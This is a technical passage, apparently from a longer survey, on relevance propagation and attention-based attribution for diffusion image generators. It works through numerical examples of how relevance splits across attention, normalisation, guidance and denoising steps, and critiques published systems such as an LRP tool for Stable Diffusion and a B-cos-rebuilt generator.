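Normalisation layers are harder. They subtract the mean, which is a linear operation, and then divide by the standard deviation:

$$f_j(x) = \frac{x_j}{g(x)}$$

Here $x$ holds the activations after the mean is subtracted, and $g(x)$ is their standard deviation. Doubling every activation leaves the output the same. A gradient-based method therefore assigns the inputs almost no relevance in total, and Achtibat and colleagues report that more than 99% of the relevance ends up in a hidden bias term. The usual remedy is to treat $g(x)$ as a constant. Each output then depends on only one input, and the identity rule applies. Achtibat and colleagues show that the same rule follows from expanding the function around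 zero instead of around the actual input.

This remedy preserves the total relevance but ignores how regions of the picture affect each other through the standard deviation. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion computes each standard deviation over the whole picture for one group of channels, so strong activations in the sky shrink the activations in the hat. The identity rule gives the sky no relevance for this effect.

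### Skip connections and the pooled vector

When a U-Net carries fine detail across from its shrinking half to its enlarging half, it places the two sets of channels side by side. Each channel keeps its own relevance, so no rule is needed. Residual connections, which add a block's output to the activations that entered it, do need one. Suppose the existing activation is 9, the block adds −4, and the sum of 5 has a relevance of 5:

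| Rule for dividing the relevance | Existing activation | Block's output |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to value | 9 | −4 |
| In proportion to absolute value | 3.46 | 1.54 |
| Equally | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) split relevance between two added numbers in proportion to their absolute values, which has the drawback that Bach and colleagues pointed out. Their program, DynamicLRP, first has to recover the two numbers from earlier in the network, because gradients don't require them and standard software doesn't store them after the addition. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, a study of a weather model, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) split the relevance equally.

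Equal division would be a poor choice for a generator with a prompt. A cross-attention layer adds its output to the picture activations, and an equal split would send half of the relevance into that layer even if it had changed almost nothing. If all of that half then went to the tokens' value vectors, ten such layers in a row would leave the latent with $2^{-10}$ of the relevance, or about 0.1%, and give the rest to the prompt regardless of the prompt's content. Proportional division avoids this, but it produces large scores of opposite sign when a block's output cancels part of the activations it is added to.

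Diffusion transformers use the pooled prompt vector to scale and shift their activations, and the scaling is a multiplication. Suppose the normalised activation is 2, the scale is 1.5 and the shift is 1, so the output is $1.5 \times 2 + 1 = 4$, with a relevance of 4. The shift receives 1, and the other 3 comes from the product of the scale and the activation. If the scale is treated as a constant, the activation receives all 3 and the prompt vector receives only the 1 from the shift. If the 3 is split equally between the scale and the activation, the prompt vector receives $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$.

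The result can even depend on how the programmer wrote the formula, although the network computes the same thing. Code for diffusion transformers often writes the scale as 1 plus a learned number, here $1 + 0.5$. The activation then contributes 2 directly, and only the remaining product, $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, is split in half. The condition vector gets 1.5 out of 4.

Part of the condition vector comes from the step number, so only some of the vector's relevance belongs to the prompt. The proportional rule can separate the two parts because the network adds them. Dividing the prompt's part among the words means continuing back through the text encoders.

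### Attention

In an attention layer, each picture position receives a weighted sum of value vectors. Consider one position, one number in the value vectors, and a prompt with two tokens. Token A has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 1, and token B has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 6:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6 = 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0$$

An attention map would show A as four times as important as B. Yet B supplied 1.2 of the output and A only 0.8.

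If the weights count as constants, the layer is linear in the values and the basic rule gives these contributions as the relevance. But the weights themselves depend on the picture and the prompt. AttnLRP therefore divides each product equally between its two factors. Achtibat and colleagues derive this from the Shapley value, a way of sharing a joint payoff by averaging over the orders in which participants could join, with zero as the baseline. Writing $A_{ji}$ for the weight of token $i$ at position $j$, $V_{ip}$ for entry $p$ of the token's value vector, and $O_{jp}$ for the output, the relevance of the weight is

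$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip}\,\frac{R(O_{jp})}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

The relevance of the value $V_{ip}$ has the same form, but the sum runs over positions instead of vector entries. With a relevance of 2.0 at the output and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the example gives:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Relevance of the weight | Relevance of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
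| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The four scores add up to 2.0. Some earlier treatments applied the basic rule to each factor separately, which would give 0.8 and 1.2 to the weights and the same to the values, for a total of 4.0.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax, which computes them from the query-key products, or logits. With $x_i$ for the logits and $s_i$ for the resulting weights, AttnLRP uses

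$$R(x_i) = x_i\Bigl(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Bigr)$$

In the example the weights have relevances of 0.4 and 0.6, so the bracket is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$ for A and $0.6 - 0.2 = +0.4$ for B. A's is negative because raising A's logit would take weight away from B, whose value is higher, and so lower the output. The product rule then divides the relevance of each logit equally between the query, which comes from the picture, and the key, which comes from the token.

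Earlier versions of LRP failed at this step because a softmax returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. Treating it like an ordinary activation function, or sharing its hidden bias equally, can give relevance to a logit of zero, and the next division then produces enormous values. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a language model answering a question about Mount Everest. Both treatments produced scores of up to about $10^{15}$ in size and maps that looked like random noise, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids the problem by letting the hidden bias absorb relevance, so the inputs' scores no longer add up to the full amount at this step.

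Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), a 2022 method, avoids the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that DAVE, a newer method for vision transformers, does the same. This is stable and preserves the total relevance, but the queries and keys get none. If a word matters mainly because it redirects attention to another word, CP-LRP credits the other word. In the Everest example, CP-LRP also gave a high score to the start-of-text marker, while AttnLRP scored the correct token highest.

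AttnLRP's softmax rule has a weakness of its own, which the two-token example shows. Adding the same number to both logits doesn't change the weights or the output, but the rule multiplies by the logits, so it does change the scores. Logits of 1.39 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do logits of 0 and −1.39. Adding up the relevance of each token's value and key gives:

| Logits of A and B | Score of A | Score of B |
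|---|---|---|
| 1.39 and 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 0 and −1.39 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The ranking of the two tokens reverses although the layer's output is the same. With the weights held constant, the scores are 0.8 and 1.2 in both cases.

### Evidence for the attention rules

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing parts of the input with a neutral value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means the scores separate important inputs from unimportant ones more clearly. The vision transformer labelled photographs, and the language model, LLaMa 2, judged film reviews in one test and predicted words from Wikipedia in the other.

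| Method | Vision transformer | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, did worse than random scores on both language tasks. AttnLRP scored best in every column, but in the vision transformer, nearly all of its improvement over the original CP-LRP came from the gamma rule in the linear layers, which raised the result from 2.53 to 6.06. Also sending relevance through the softmax added only 0.13, and Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping this step in vision transformers when speed matters.

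They also measured how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a reading question. For Mixtral, a language model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, the rate was 96% with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. For Flan-T5, the rates were 94% and 91%, so the choice of rule made little difference. Flan-T5 is the closest of these models to a U-Net with a prompt, because one half of it reads the text through cross-attention. None of the models was a diffusion model, so it is unknown how far these gains carry over to image generators.

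*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues against dividing a product's relevance equally between its factors, because the scores then depend on the order of multiplication. Take $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, halving the relevance at each multiplication gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The paper tests this on a small attention network without a softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits, by computing the same function with its products grouped in two ways. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

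They also compared the scores with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in output. CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out on short film reviews, using the language model BERT, while AttnLRP had 0.22. On longer reviews the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the benefit of skipping the softmax came from the middle and later layers. When You and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short reviews and CP-LRP on the long ones.

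Leave-one-out is not a neutral test, though. You et al. remove a token by masking it, so the remaining tokens take over its attention. In the two-token example, masking A leaves B with all the weight, and the output rises from 2 to 6. Masking B lowers it to 1. The leave-one-out scores are therefore −4 for A and +1 for B, whereas the contributions were 0.8 and 1.2. Because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a token rather than what the token supplied to the original output, a low correlation with it doesn't by itself show that LRP has failed.

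### A transformer U-Net in practice

Kasteleyn and Lucic's work on Aurora, a weather forecasting model, shows how these choices can be combined in a network built much like a denoising network. Aurora has the shape of a U-Net but uses transformer blocks. They used Zennit to study its small version.

They used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ for all linear and convolutional layers, the identity rule for normalisation and an equal split at skip connections. Aurora's attention works within small windows of the map, and some of its blocks shift the map before splitting it into windows. Relevance would land in the wrong place unless this shift were reversed on the way back, so they wrapped the attention layers to reverse it. Some divisions still produced invalid numbers in quiet parts of the atmosphere. They replaced these with zeros, which keeps the relevance maps readable but loses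 any relevance that belonged there.

To explain one region, they multiplied the latent activations by a mask of Europe and used the result as the starting relevance. One could mask an image generator's latent activations in the same way. Starting from the activations themselves makes the target score their unweighted sum over the region, and in a latent the signs in such a sum are arbitrary. The maps also explain Aurora's internal representation of Europe rather than its forecast.

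For the Great Storm of 1987, the relevance was concentrated around the cyclone's head and its fronts. As a test, Kasteleyn and Lucic masked the 1% of input pixels with the highest relevance in the North Atlantic and measured the change in predicted air pressure over the target region. The squared change was 3.31 times as large as when they masked random pixels. This is encouraging, since errors in the shifts or skips could easily have scattered the relevance. But random masking is a weak baseline, because masking the places with the strongest wind might change the prediction just as much. The result also comes from a single storm.

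### Diffusion transformers

No published work appears to apply LRP to a diffusion transformer. The LRP system of Auman and colleagues works on a version of Stable Diffusion that uses a U-Net. *Making ML models more transparent* comes from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of LRP's developers work. It describes LRP for transformers and for Mamba, another type of language model, and an extension of LRP that explains why an image network treats two pictures as similar. It mentions image generators only as a potential future application.

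Software is part of the reason. According to Lee and Millan Arias, AttnLRP's library, LXT, supports several families of language models and vision transformers but needs a specially modified copy of each model. DynamicLRP avoids this by defining rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. In tests on 15 architectures, including speech and chart-reading models, these rules covered 99.92% of the operations. A diffusion transformer built from the same operations should need no special code.

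A single call takes little compute. According to LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, the library replaces gradients with relevance during an ordinary backward pass, so the scores are available at every layer. That would be useful with joint attention, where text and picture tokens exchange information in every block. One could follow the relevance of "hat" from block to block and see how much of the score in a text row came from the picture, before reading off the final score where the prompt enters.

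Position is also an input, so it should receive part of the relevance. A diffusion transformer adds a position vector to each patch of the latent, and the proportional rule divides the relevance between the patch's content and its position in the picture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers wrongly left out the share for position.

The choice of product rule would matter more here than in the models tested so far, because each attention branch of a diffusion transformer contains several products in a row. The condition vector scales the activations, the attention weights multiply the resulting values, and a gate from the condition vector multiplies the output. Working backwards, a rule that splits relevance equally at each product gives 1/2 of the branch's relevance to the gate, 1/4 to the attention weights, and 1/8 each to the scale and the activations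 (ignoring shifts and biases). The gate and the scale would therefore receive 5/8 of the relevance in every attention branch, regardless of the picture. If the gates, scales and attention weights were treated as constants, the activations would receive all of it.

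## Carrying relevance across the denoising steps

Relevance scores for a single call of the denoising network explain only that call's prediction. Explaining the hat in the finished picture requires tracing relevance from a target score on the final latent back through every step to the starting noise, and adding up the prompt's share from each step.

### Two steps worked by hand

Take a latent $x$ that is a single number and a condition $c$, and suppose every step computes

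$$x' = 0.9x + 0.2c$$

With $x = 1$ and $c = 3$, the first step gives $0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5$ and the second gives $1.35 + 0.6 = 1.95$. LRP's basic rule divides the 1.95 in proportion to the two contributions, so the condition receives 0.60 and the latent 1.35. The latent's 1.35 then goes back through the first step, where the noise supplied 0.9 of the 1.5 and the condition supplied 0.6:

$$1.35 \times \frac{0.9}{1.5} = 0.81, \qquad 1.35 \times \frac{0.6}{1.5} = 0.54$$

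| Source | Share of the result |
|---|---|
| Starting noise | 0.81 |
| Condition, first step | 0.54 |
| Condition, second step | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.95 |

The condition supplied 1.14 in total. Reading only the last step attributes 0.60 to the condition and the rest to the latent, which misses the 0.54 that the condition supplied earlier. The error grows with the number of steps. After 30 steps of the same rule, the result is about 5.79, of which the condition supplied 5.75, but reading only the last step still gives 0.60, about a tenth of the condition's contribution.

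Explaining each step separately and adding up the scores doesn't work either. The condition added 0.6 to the latent at each of the two steps, but the second step also shrank the first contribution to 0.54, so the separate scores add up to 1.2 instead of 1.14. In a real generator a later step may amplify an earlier contribution, erase it or reverse its sign.

Separate scores for each step can still show how the prompt affected generation at a given moment. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* uses them this way in an experiment where a text diffusion model filled in the missing middle sentence of a five-sentence story. At the first steps, how heavily the model drew on the surrounding sentences was unrelated to how well the finished sentence matched the original. A relation appeared later and strengthened, but averaging over all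 the steps hid it.

Some methods weight the steps before adding them up. Yadeta's master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (2025), does this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a score for how well the picture matches the prompt. At every step, the method takes the gradient of that score with respect to each token's vector and multiplies it by the step's estimated importance. It then adds up the results and rescales the token scores to sum to 1.

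The chain shows why the weights are a problem for explaining the finished picture. The slope of the final result with respect to $c$ is 0.18 through the first step and 0.20 through the second. Adding these without weights and multiplying by $c = 3$ gives the right answer, 1.14. A backward pass from the final picture already accounts for how much of each step's effect survives, so a further weight counts this twice. Rescaled scores also always sum to 1, not to the change in the target, although Yadeta presents the rescaling as satisfying completeness.

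The region mask should be applied only at the end of the denoising chain. As relevance is traced back through the earlier steps, it should be allowed to spread beyond the hat, because the cells that became the face may have helped determine where the brim went. Reapplying the mask at every step would discard their contribution.

### The part of the latent that bypasses the network

In the two-step chain the whole update is one formula. A real sampler carries part of the latent straight over to the next step and adds a multiple of the network's prediction:

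$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t + b_t e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the prediction, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are numbers fixed by the noise schedule. The relevance of $x_{t-1}$ therefore splits in two. One part goes directly to $x_t$. The other enters the denoising network at its output, and the rules for its layers divide that part among $x_t$, the prompt, the step number and the biases. Adding the two amounts that reach $x_t$ gives the relevance to carry into the step before. At the end of the run,

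$$T(x_0) = R_{\text{noise}} + \sum_t R_t^{\text{prompt}} + \sum_t R_t^{\text{other}}$$

where $T$ is the target score and "other" covers the step numbers, the biases and whatever the rules lose. Small losses matter more here than in a single call. If each step loses 10% of the relevance that passes through it, about 4% is left after 30 steps.

The scores also depend on what the network predicts. In the sampler described at the start, $a_t$ is $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, which is slightly more than 1. Over a whole run these factors multiply to $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, or 10 if $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.01. A cell that starts at 0.8 then contributes 8 by the direct route to a final value of perhaps 0.5, and the noise predictions must subtract the other 7.5. Much of that 7.5 is attributed back to the latent, since the noise that the network predicts is largely the noise it received. The cell's final score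 is what remains after large positive and negative amounts cancel, so a modest error in either can be larger than the score itself.

Networks that predict the clean image avoid most of this. A common deterministic sampler, DDIM, computes

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

where $\hat x_0$ and $\hat\epsilon$ are the estimates of the clean image and the noise. Either one determines the other, given $x_t$. For a step that raises $\bar\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.36, the update in terms of the noise is $1.2x_t - 0.24\hat\epsilon$. In terms of the clean image it is $0.92x_t + 0.14\hat x_0$. Both give the same new latent, but in the second form the old latent fades and each prediction adds to the picture.

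### Guidance

Guidance creates a similar cancellation within a single step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, a study that maps prompt words to image regions using attention weights, ran Stable Diffusion 2 at its default guidance weight of 7.5. Suppose that at some step the conditional prediction sums to 1.2 over the hat and the unconditional prediction to 1.0. The guided sum is $1.0 + 7.5 \times 0.2 = 2.5$. A program that passes relevance back through the two predictions separately works with

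$$7.5 \times 1.2 - 6.5 \times 1.0 = 9.0 - 6.5 = 2.5$$

The conditional call starts with a relevance of 9.0 and the unconditional call with −6.5, which add up to the correct total. But if the rules lose 5% of the relevance in the conditional call, the loss is 0.45, or 30% of the 1.5 by which the guided prediction exceeds the unconditional one.

A safer method is to attribute the difference between the two predictions, here 0.2, and then multiply the scores by 7.5. Integrated gradients from the null prompt to the real one, with the latent fixed, already attribute this difference, so the prompt's tokens share the whole 1.5. The remaining 1.0, the unconditional prediction, goes to the latent, and attribution at earlier steps divides it further. This also credits the prompt for its effect on the unconditional prediction through the latent.

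With LRP the difference is harder to isolate, because the method doesn't compare the input with a baseline. One can run it on both calls and subtract the scores. Suppose the latent receives 1.0 and the prompt 0.2 in the conditional call, while the latent receives 0.9 and the null token 0.1 in the unconditional call. The differences are 0.1 for the latent and 0.1 for the prompt, or 0.75 each after multiplying by 7.5. This assigns half of the prompt's effect to the latent, although the latent was identical in both calls. That split can be defended, since the prompt may work by changing how the network uses the latent, but it doesn't measure what adding the prompt changed.

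### Fresh noise during sampling

When a sampler adds noise at every step, each noise draw is another input. Suppose the two-step chain adds noise of 0.1 after the first step and −0.05 after the second, so the result is now 1.99. The starting noise and the condition keep their shares of 0.81, 0.54 and 0.60, while the first draw gets 0.09 and the second gets −0.05. The same rule applies, provided the program saves the draws or the random seed that produced them.

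The scores then explain that run only. The same prompt and starting noise with different draws could give a different hat, or no hat in that place. Bernold and colleagues can't assign the fresh noise in their redesigned generator to any of the inputs they explain, so they treat each draw as a bias and avoid the problem by using DDIM without added noise. DDIM without added noise is also the simplest choice for attribution in general. If a generator needs fresh noise to work, the noise's total share belongs in the result beside the shares of the prompt and the starting noise.

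### Memory and time

LRP divides relevance in proportion to activations, so the backward pass needs the activations of every network call. Storing them all takes memory proportional to the number of steps. *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) describes the same problem for gradients and solves it by storing only the partly denoised images and recomputing each network call when the backward pass reaches it. *DITTO* (2024), which uses gradients to steer a music generator, does the same. It reports that this method doubles the number of network calls but needs only enough memory for one call plus the stored latents. Fifty latents of 16,384 four-byte numbers take up only 3.3 megabytes.

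A 50-step run with guidance makes 100 network calls. An LRP pass recomputes those 100 calls and goes backwards through each. Integrated gradients over the whole run, with 100 points on the path, would repeat this work 100 times, which is a practical argument for LRP.

Researchers who fine-tune generators to raise a scoring network's output need the same backward pass, but they often shorten it. With recomputation, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) could backpropagate through the whole run, but training was faster and worked better with only the last few steps. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), on video generators, found that extending the pass from the last step to the last four raised a quality score from 53.16 to 55.38 and peak memory from 56 to 75 gigabytes. Most of the quality gain came from the first extra step. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) differentiates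 only the step at which the variable being optimised enters.

These shortcuts work poorly for attribution. *Diffusion-DRF* acknowledges that the shortened gradient is biased, but a biased gradient can still improve a generator if it points in a helpful direction. An explanation that skips steps, however, omits whatever the inputs contributed at those steps. In the 30-step chain, the last four steps contain only 36% of what the condition contributed. The prompt enters at every step, so differentiating any single step would miss part of its contribution.

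Long chains can also be numerically unstable. As *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) explains, the backward pass multiplies the gradient by another matrix at each step, so the gradient can grow or shrink exponentially. A factor of 1.1 per step becomes 117 after 50 steps, and a factor of 0.9 becomes 0.005. A conserving version of LRP keeps the total fixed, but individual scores can still grow large. For example, a total of 1 can be the sum of 1,000 and −999.

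### The objection that every pixel needs its own pass

Tang and colleagues considered gradients but rejected them because, they wrote, their question would require a backward pass through all the denoising steps for every pixel. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels would need 262,144 passes.

The objection holds if every pixel needs a separate explanation. A backward pass computes how one number depends on all the inputs, so each number to be explained needs its own pass. Once the hat's pixels are combined into one target score, a single pass carries the relevance of all of them back together, whether the mask covers 50 pixels or 50,000. Explaining the hat, the face and the background separately takes three passes.

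Tang and colleagues wanted the reverse, a map over the whole picture for each word. Backward passes are a poor way to get one, but for slope-times-input scores, forward differentiation takes less computation. It starts with a change in one word's vector and follows its effect through the run to every pixel at once. A six-word prompt then needs six forward passes, though each must run through all the denoising steps.

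### LRP applied to Stable Diffusion

Lakhani and colleagues list 11 of 81 studies of diffusion models under input attribution, and none of the 11 uses relevance propagation. A 2025 workshop paper by Auman and colleagues appears to describe the only application of LRP to an existing image generator.

The system works in three stages. During generation, code attached to the U-Net's layers records what each layer computes. The system saves these activations at every step, more than 500 states in all, along with the weights, the latent, the step vector, the data on the skip connections and the guided noise prediction. In the second stage, a separate program works through the steps in reverse, starting from the last stored activation. It passes relevance back through the U-Net and records scores for the latent and for the attention layers' queries, keys and values. It then normalises the latent's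 scores and uses them as the starting relevance for the preceding network call. The third stage turns the stored scores into heatmaps of positive, negative and combined relevance, and into bar charts for the words of the prompt. Users explore the results in a web browser, with a slider for the denoising step and an optional logarithmic scale that makes faint scores easier to see.

This carries relevance through the whole run and keeps positive and negative scores separate. However, the published pseudocode assigns all of the latent's relevance to the previous network call. It has no step for the part of the latent that bypasses the network, or for dividing relevance between the conditional and unconditional predictions. The paper doesn't detail the routine that propagates relevance within each step, so the code may handle both there. If it doesn't, the method credits the network for values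 that the sampler only carried over.

The normalisation is a clearer problem, because rescaling at every step breaks conservation. In the two-step chain, the latent's relevance after the second step is 1.35. Rescaled to 1, it divides into 0.6 for the noise and 0.4 for the condition. The condition's scores for the two steps become 0.40 and 0.60 instead of 0.54 and 0.60, and the total falls from 1.95 to 1.60. Over 30 steps, each with its own factor, the scores are no longer on a common scale. Rescaling helps keep the numbers manageable, and it would do no harm if the program stored each factor and multiplied it back in at the end.

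Auman and colleagues demonstrate the system on the prompt "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill":

| Iteration | Picture | Word scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mostly noise | All very low; "photo" and "window" slightly negative |
| 13 | Rough outlines of a cat and a window | "cat" and "sitting" rising; "photo" and "window" lower |
| 20 | The cat's features are more distinct | "cat" and "sitting" much higher; "photo" and "window" diminished |
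| 30 | Nearly complete | "cat" and "sitting" dominate |

They interpret this as the model gradually refining its understanding of the prompt. But only the latent changes during generation. The network's weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing between iterations 2 and 30. The rise of "cat" is also hard to interpret, because the bars being compared come from different steps and have been rescaled. Comparing words within one step is safer, and there the low score of "window" is odd, since a window is one of the first things to take shape. Perhaps "sill" or "sitting" led the model to draw the window, or the text encoder had already mixed "window" into the vectors of other words. The scores might also be wrong. A mask over the window would have made the question more specific, but the system explains the whole array at once.

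The paper evaluated the site by surveying 35 people, 30 students and 5 researchers, most of whom knew little about generative AI. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of Stable Diffusion at 1.97 before using the site and 3.83 afterwards. They rated ease of navigation at 4.38. The lowest usability rating, 3.77, was for how easy it was to understand the plots and graphs, which show the relevance scores.

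The survey measured whether people liked the site and felt that they had learned something from it. It had no control group, and the site also offers written explanations and pictures of each denoising step, which could account for the improvement. A version with incorrect heatmaps might have scored just as well. The paper reports no test of faithfulness, such as checking whether removing a high-scoring word changes the picture more than removing a low-scoring one. It shows that someone can apply relevance propagation to a full Stable Diffusion run and display the result, but not whether the scores are correct.

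### A generator rebuilt to be explained

Bernold and colleagues took a different approach and changed the network, so that each output is a sum of contributions from the prompt with as little left over as possible. They replaced the linear and convolutional layers in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with B-cos layers, which other researchers had developed for classifiers. A B-cos unit computes

$$f(x) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^{\top} x$$

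where $w$ holds its weights, $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1, and $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit without a bias. With a larger $B$, the unit responds strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Take $\hat w = (1, 0)$, $B = 2$ and the input $(3, 4)$. A linear unit would return 3. The cosine is $3/5$, so the B-cos unit returns $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. For the input $(5, 0)$, which has the same length but is perfectly aligned, it returns 5.

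For a given input the factor of 0.6 is just a number, and the unit acts like a linear one with weights $(0.6, 0)$. A stack of such layers acts like a product of matrices, so the whole network computes

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

The matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input, but once it is known, we can read off each input's contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. No propagation rule has to be chosen afterwards because the choice is built into the design. Holding $W(x)$ fixed gives an input no credit for its effect on the cosines, much as treating attention weights as constants gives the keys no credit.

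A generator needs several more changes. Bernold and colleagues removed the learned biases because a bias can't be credited to any input. In cross-attention, they replaced the layer that computes the tokens' values with a B-cos layer and treated the picture's activations as constants. Their network predicts the clean image instead of the noise. They gave the noise a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 to match pixel values between 0 and 1. They also simplified the U-Net by using one residual block instead of two in each stage of the downsampling half.

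When only the prompt is explained, the noisy image and the step number act as biases that can't be removed, so $W(x)x$ for the prompt accounts for only part of each picture.

Bernold and colleagues chose 20,000 captioned images for each of five objects (bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins) and trained for a million steps of three images each. Training took about three days on one consumer graphics card.

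To check how much of the picture the prompt's contributions explain, the researchers added them up to form an image. For "a penguin with green hat", generated in four steps, the raw reconstruction was noticeably too dark. They corrected this by dividing each colour value by the sum of itself and its complement, which should equal 1 in a correctly encoded picture. After the correction, the mean squared error was 0.0045, a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range.

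The correction makes the small reconstruction error weaker evidence of completeness than it appears. Suppose a pixel's red value is 0.8 and its complement 0.2, and the prompt's contributions to them are 0.4 and 0.1. The corrected value is $0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8$, which matches the pixel perfectly even though half of each value came from sources other than the prompt. The small error therefore shows only that the contributions have the right colours in the right proportions, and only for one picture from a very short run. Bernold and colleagues nevertheless conclude on their conference poster that the summary captures the complete diffusion process.

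A version that predicts noise did much worse on this check, as expected from the cancellation between noise and predictions. Its reconstruction looked like noise. When the team added the starting noise back in, the outline of a penguin was faintly visible, but its orange beak and feet were bright blue. This version used the full text encoder, and the marker that ends the prompt received more relevance than the prompt's words. The 70 padding tokens together received about 45%. Bernold and colleagues suggest that these tokens may support general denoising that has little to do with the prompt, and they advise caution with any conclusions from this model.

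### What the token scores look like

For the main version, the team averaged each token's score over the captions in the dataset that contain it. The score is the token's percentage share of the prompt's contributions to the whole picture:

| Token | Mean score | Token | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| muffins | 30.1% | red | 9.3% |
| flamingo | 27.8% | with | 5.8% |
| banana | 20.6% | a | 3.0% |
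| hat | 17.2% | cute | 2.3% |
| cat | 15.6% | stock | 1.3% |

Nouns for visible things score higher than articles and words like "stock", which usually describes an image's licence. Frequency doesn't explain the ranking, since the correlation between a token's score and its number of occurrences was only −0.145. Caption length might explain some of it. The scores in each prompt sum to 100%, so a word that tends to occur in short captions shares that total with fewer words and gets a higher average.

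A few experiments with edited prompts agree with the relevance scores. Replacing the high-scoring "flamingo" with "pizza" changed the picture completely, while replacing "small" with "big" changed only some colours. But a high score doesn't mean the network has used the word correctly. In one picture, Bernold and colleagues found a purple, cloud-like shape in a corner, and they suggest that the network may associate purple with "flamingo".

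The team proposes using the scores to detect failed pictures. When a prompt asked for a shark and none appeared, "shark" scored 0.18%. Sharks weren't among the five training objects, so the network had little chance to learn the word, and the score correctly shows that it contributed almost nothing. But this is only one example, and the paper doesn't report how often a low score accompanies a missing object or how often it is a false alarm. A fixed threshold would be hard to set because "stock" and "cute" also score low in pictures with nothing wrong. Comparing a word's score with its usual score would be more informative.

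The images are also worse. Bernold and colleagues acknowledge a loss of quality, and the poster attributes it to predicting the clean image. Leaving out the text encoder slightly improved the standard quality measure, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, but the team distrusts the explanations from that version. The version with the best explanations therefore scores slightly worse. An explanation of the rebuilt generator also doesn't explain a picture from the original Stable Diffusion, which has different weights and performs different computations.

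### Restricting the scores to a region

The published B-cos scores add up contributions over every pixel, so they can't tell which word produced the hat. The poster lists pixel-level attribution as a next step. The change required is small, because $W(x)$ already contains a contribution for each pixel. With $m_p$ for the mask weight at pixel $p$, the contribution of token $i$ to the region is

$$C_i(m) = \sum_{p,k} m_p \left[W(x)_i\,x_i\right]_{p,k}$$

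where $k$ runs over the six colour channels and $x_i$ is the token's vector. Setting every $m_p$ to 1 gives the sum behind the published scores.

A word's share of the relevance can be very different within a region than over the whole picture. Suppose "penguin" contributes 6 inside the hat and 30 elsewhere, while "green" contributes 9 inside the hat and 3 elsewhere. Over the whole picture, "penguin" gets 75% and "green" 25%, but within the hat "penguin" gets 40% and "green" 60%.

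This takes no more computation than before. Bernold and colleagues never build the full matrix $W(x)$, which would be enormous. They sum the outputs first, then make one backward pass that gives all the token scores at once. A mask only changes the weights in that sum. It could also weight the channels, to find what made the hat green rather than what made it appear at all.

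## Mapping prompt words to image regions with attention

Most people who want to connect a prompt word with part of a generated picture save the attention weights that the network already computes during generation and display them as heatmaps. Unlike relevance propagation, this requires no backward pass. Tang and colleagues introduced the approach for large diffusion generators in 2022 as diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM). They had also considered altering the input and observing how the picture changes, but in pilot experiments even minor alterations led to very different pictures.

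### How DAAM builds a map

DAAM works on a U-Net with cross-attention. Tang and colleagues collect the attention weights from every head, layer and denoising step. The layers work on grids of different sizes, so they enlarge each grid to the size of the picture with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the original ones. Then they add up the enlarged grids:

$$D_k(x,y) = \sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} \tilde a_k^{(t,l,h)}(x,y)$$

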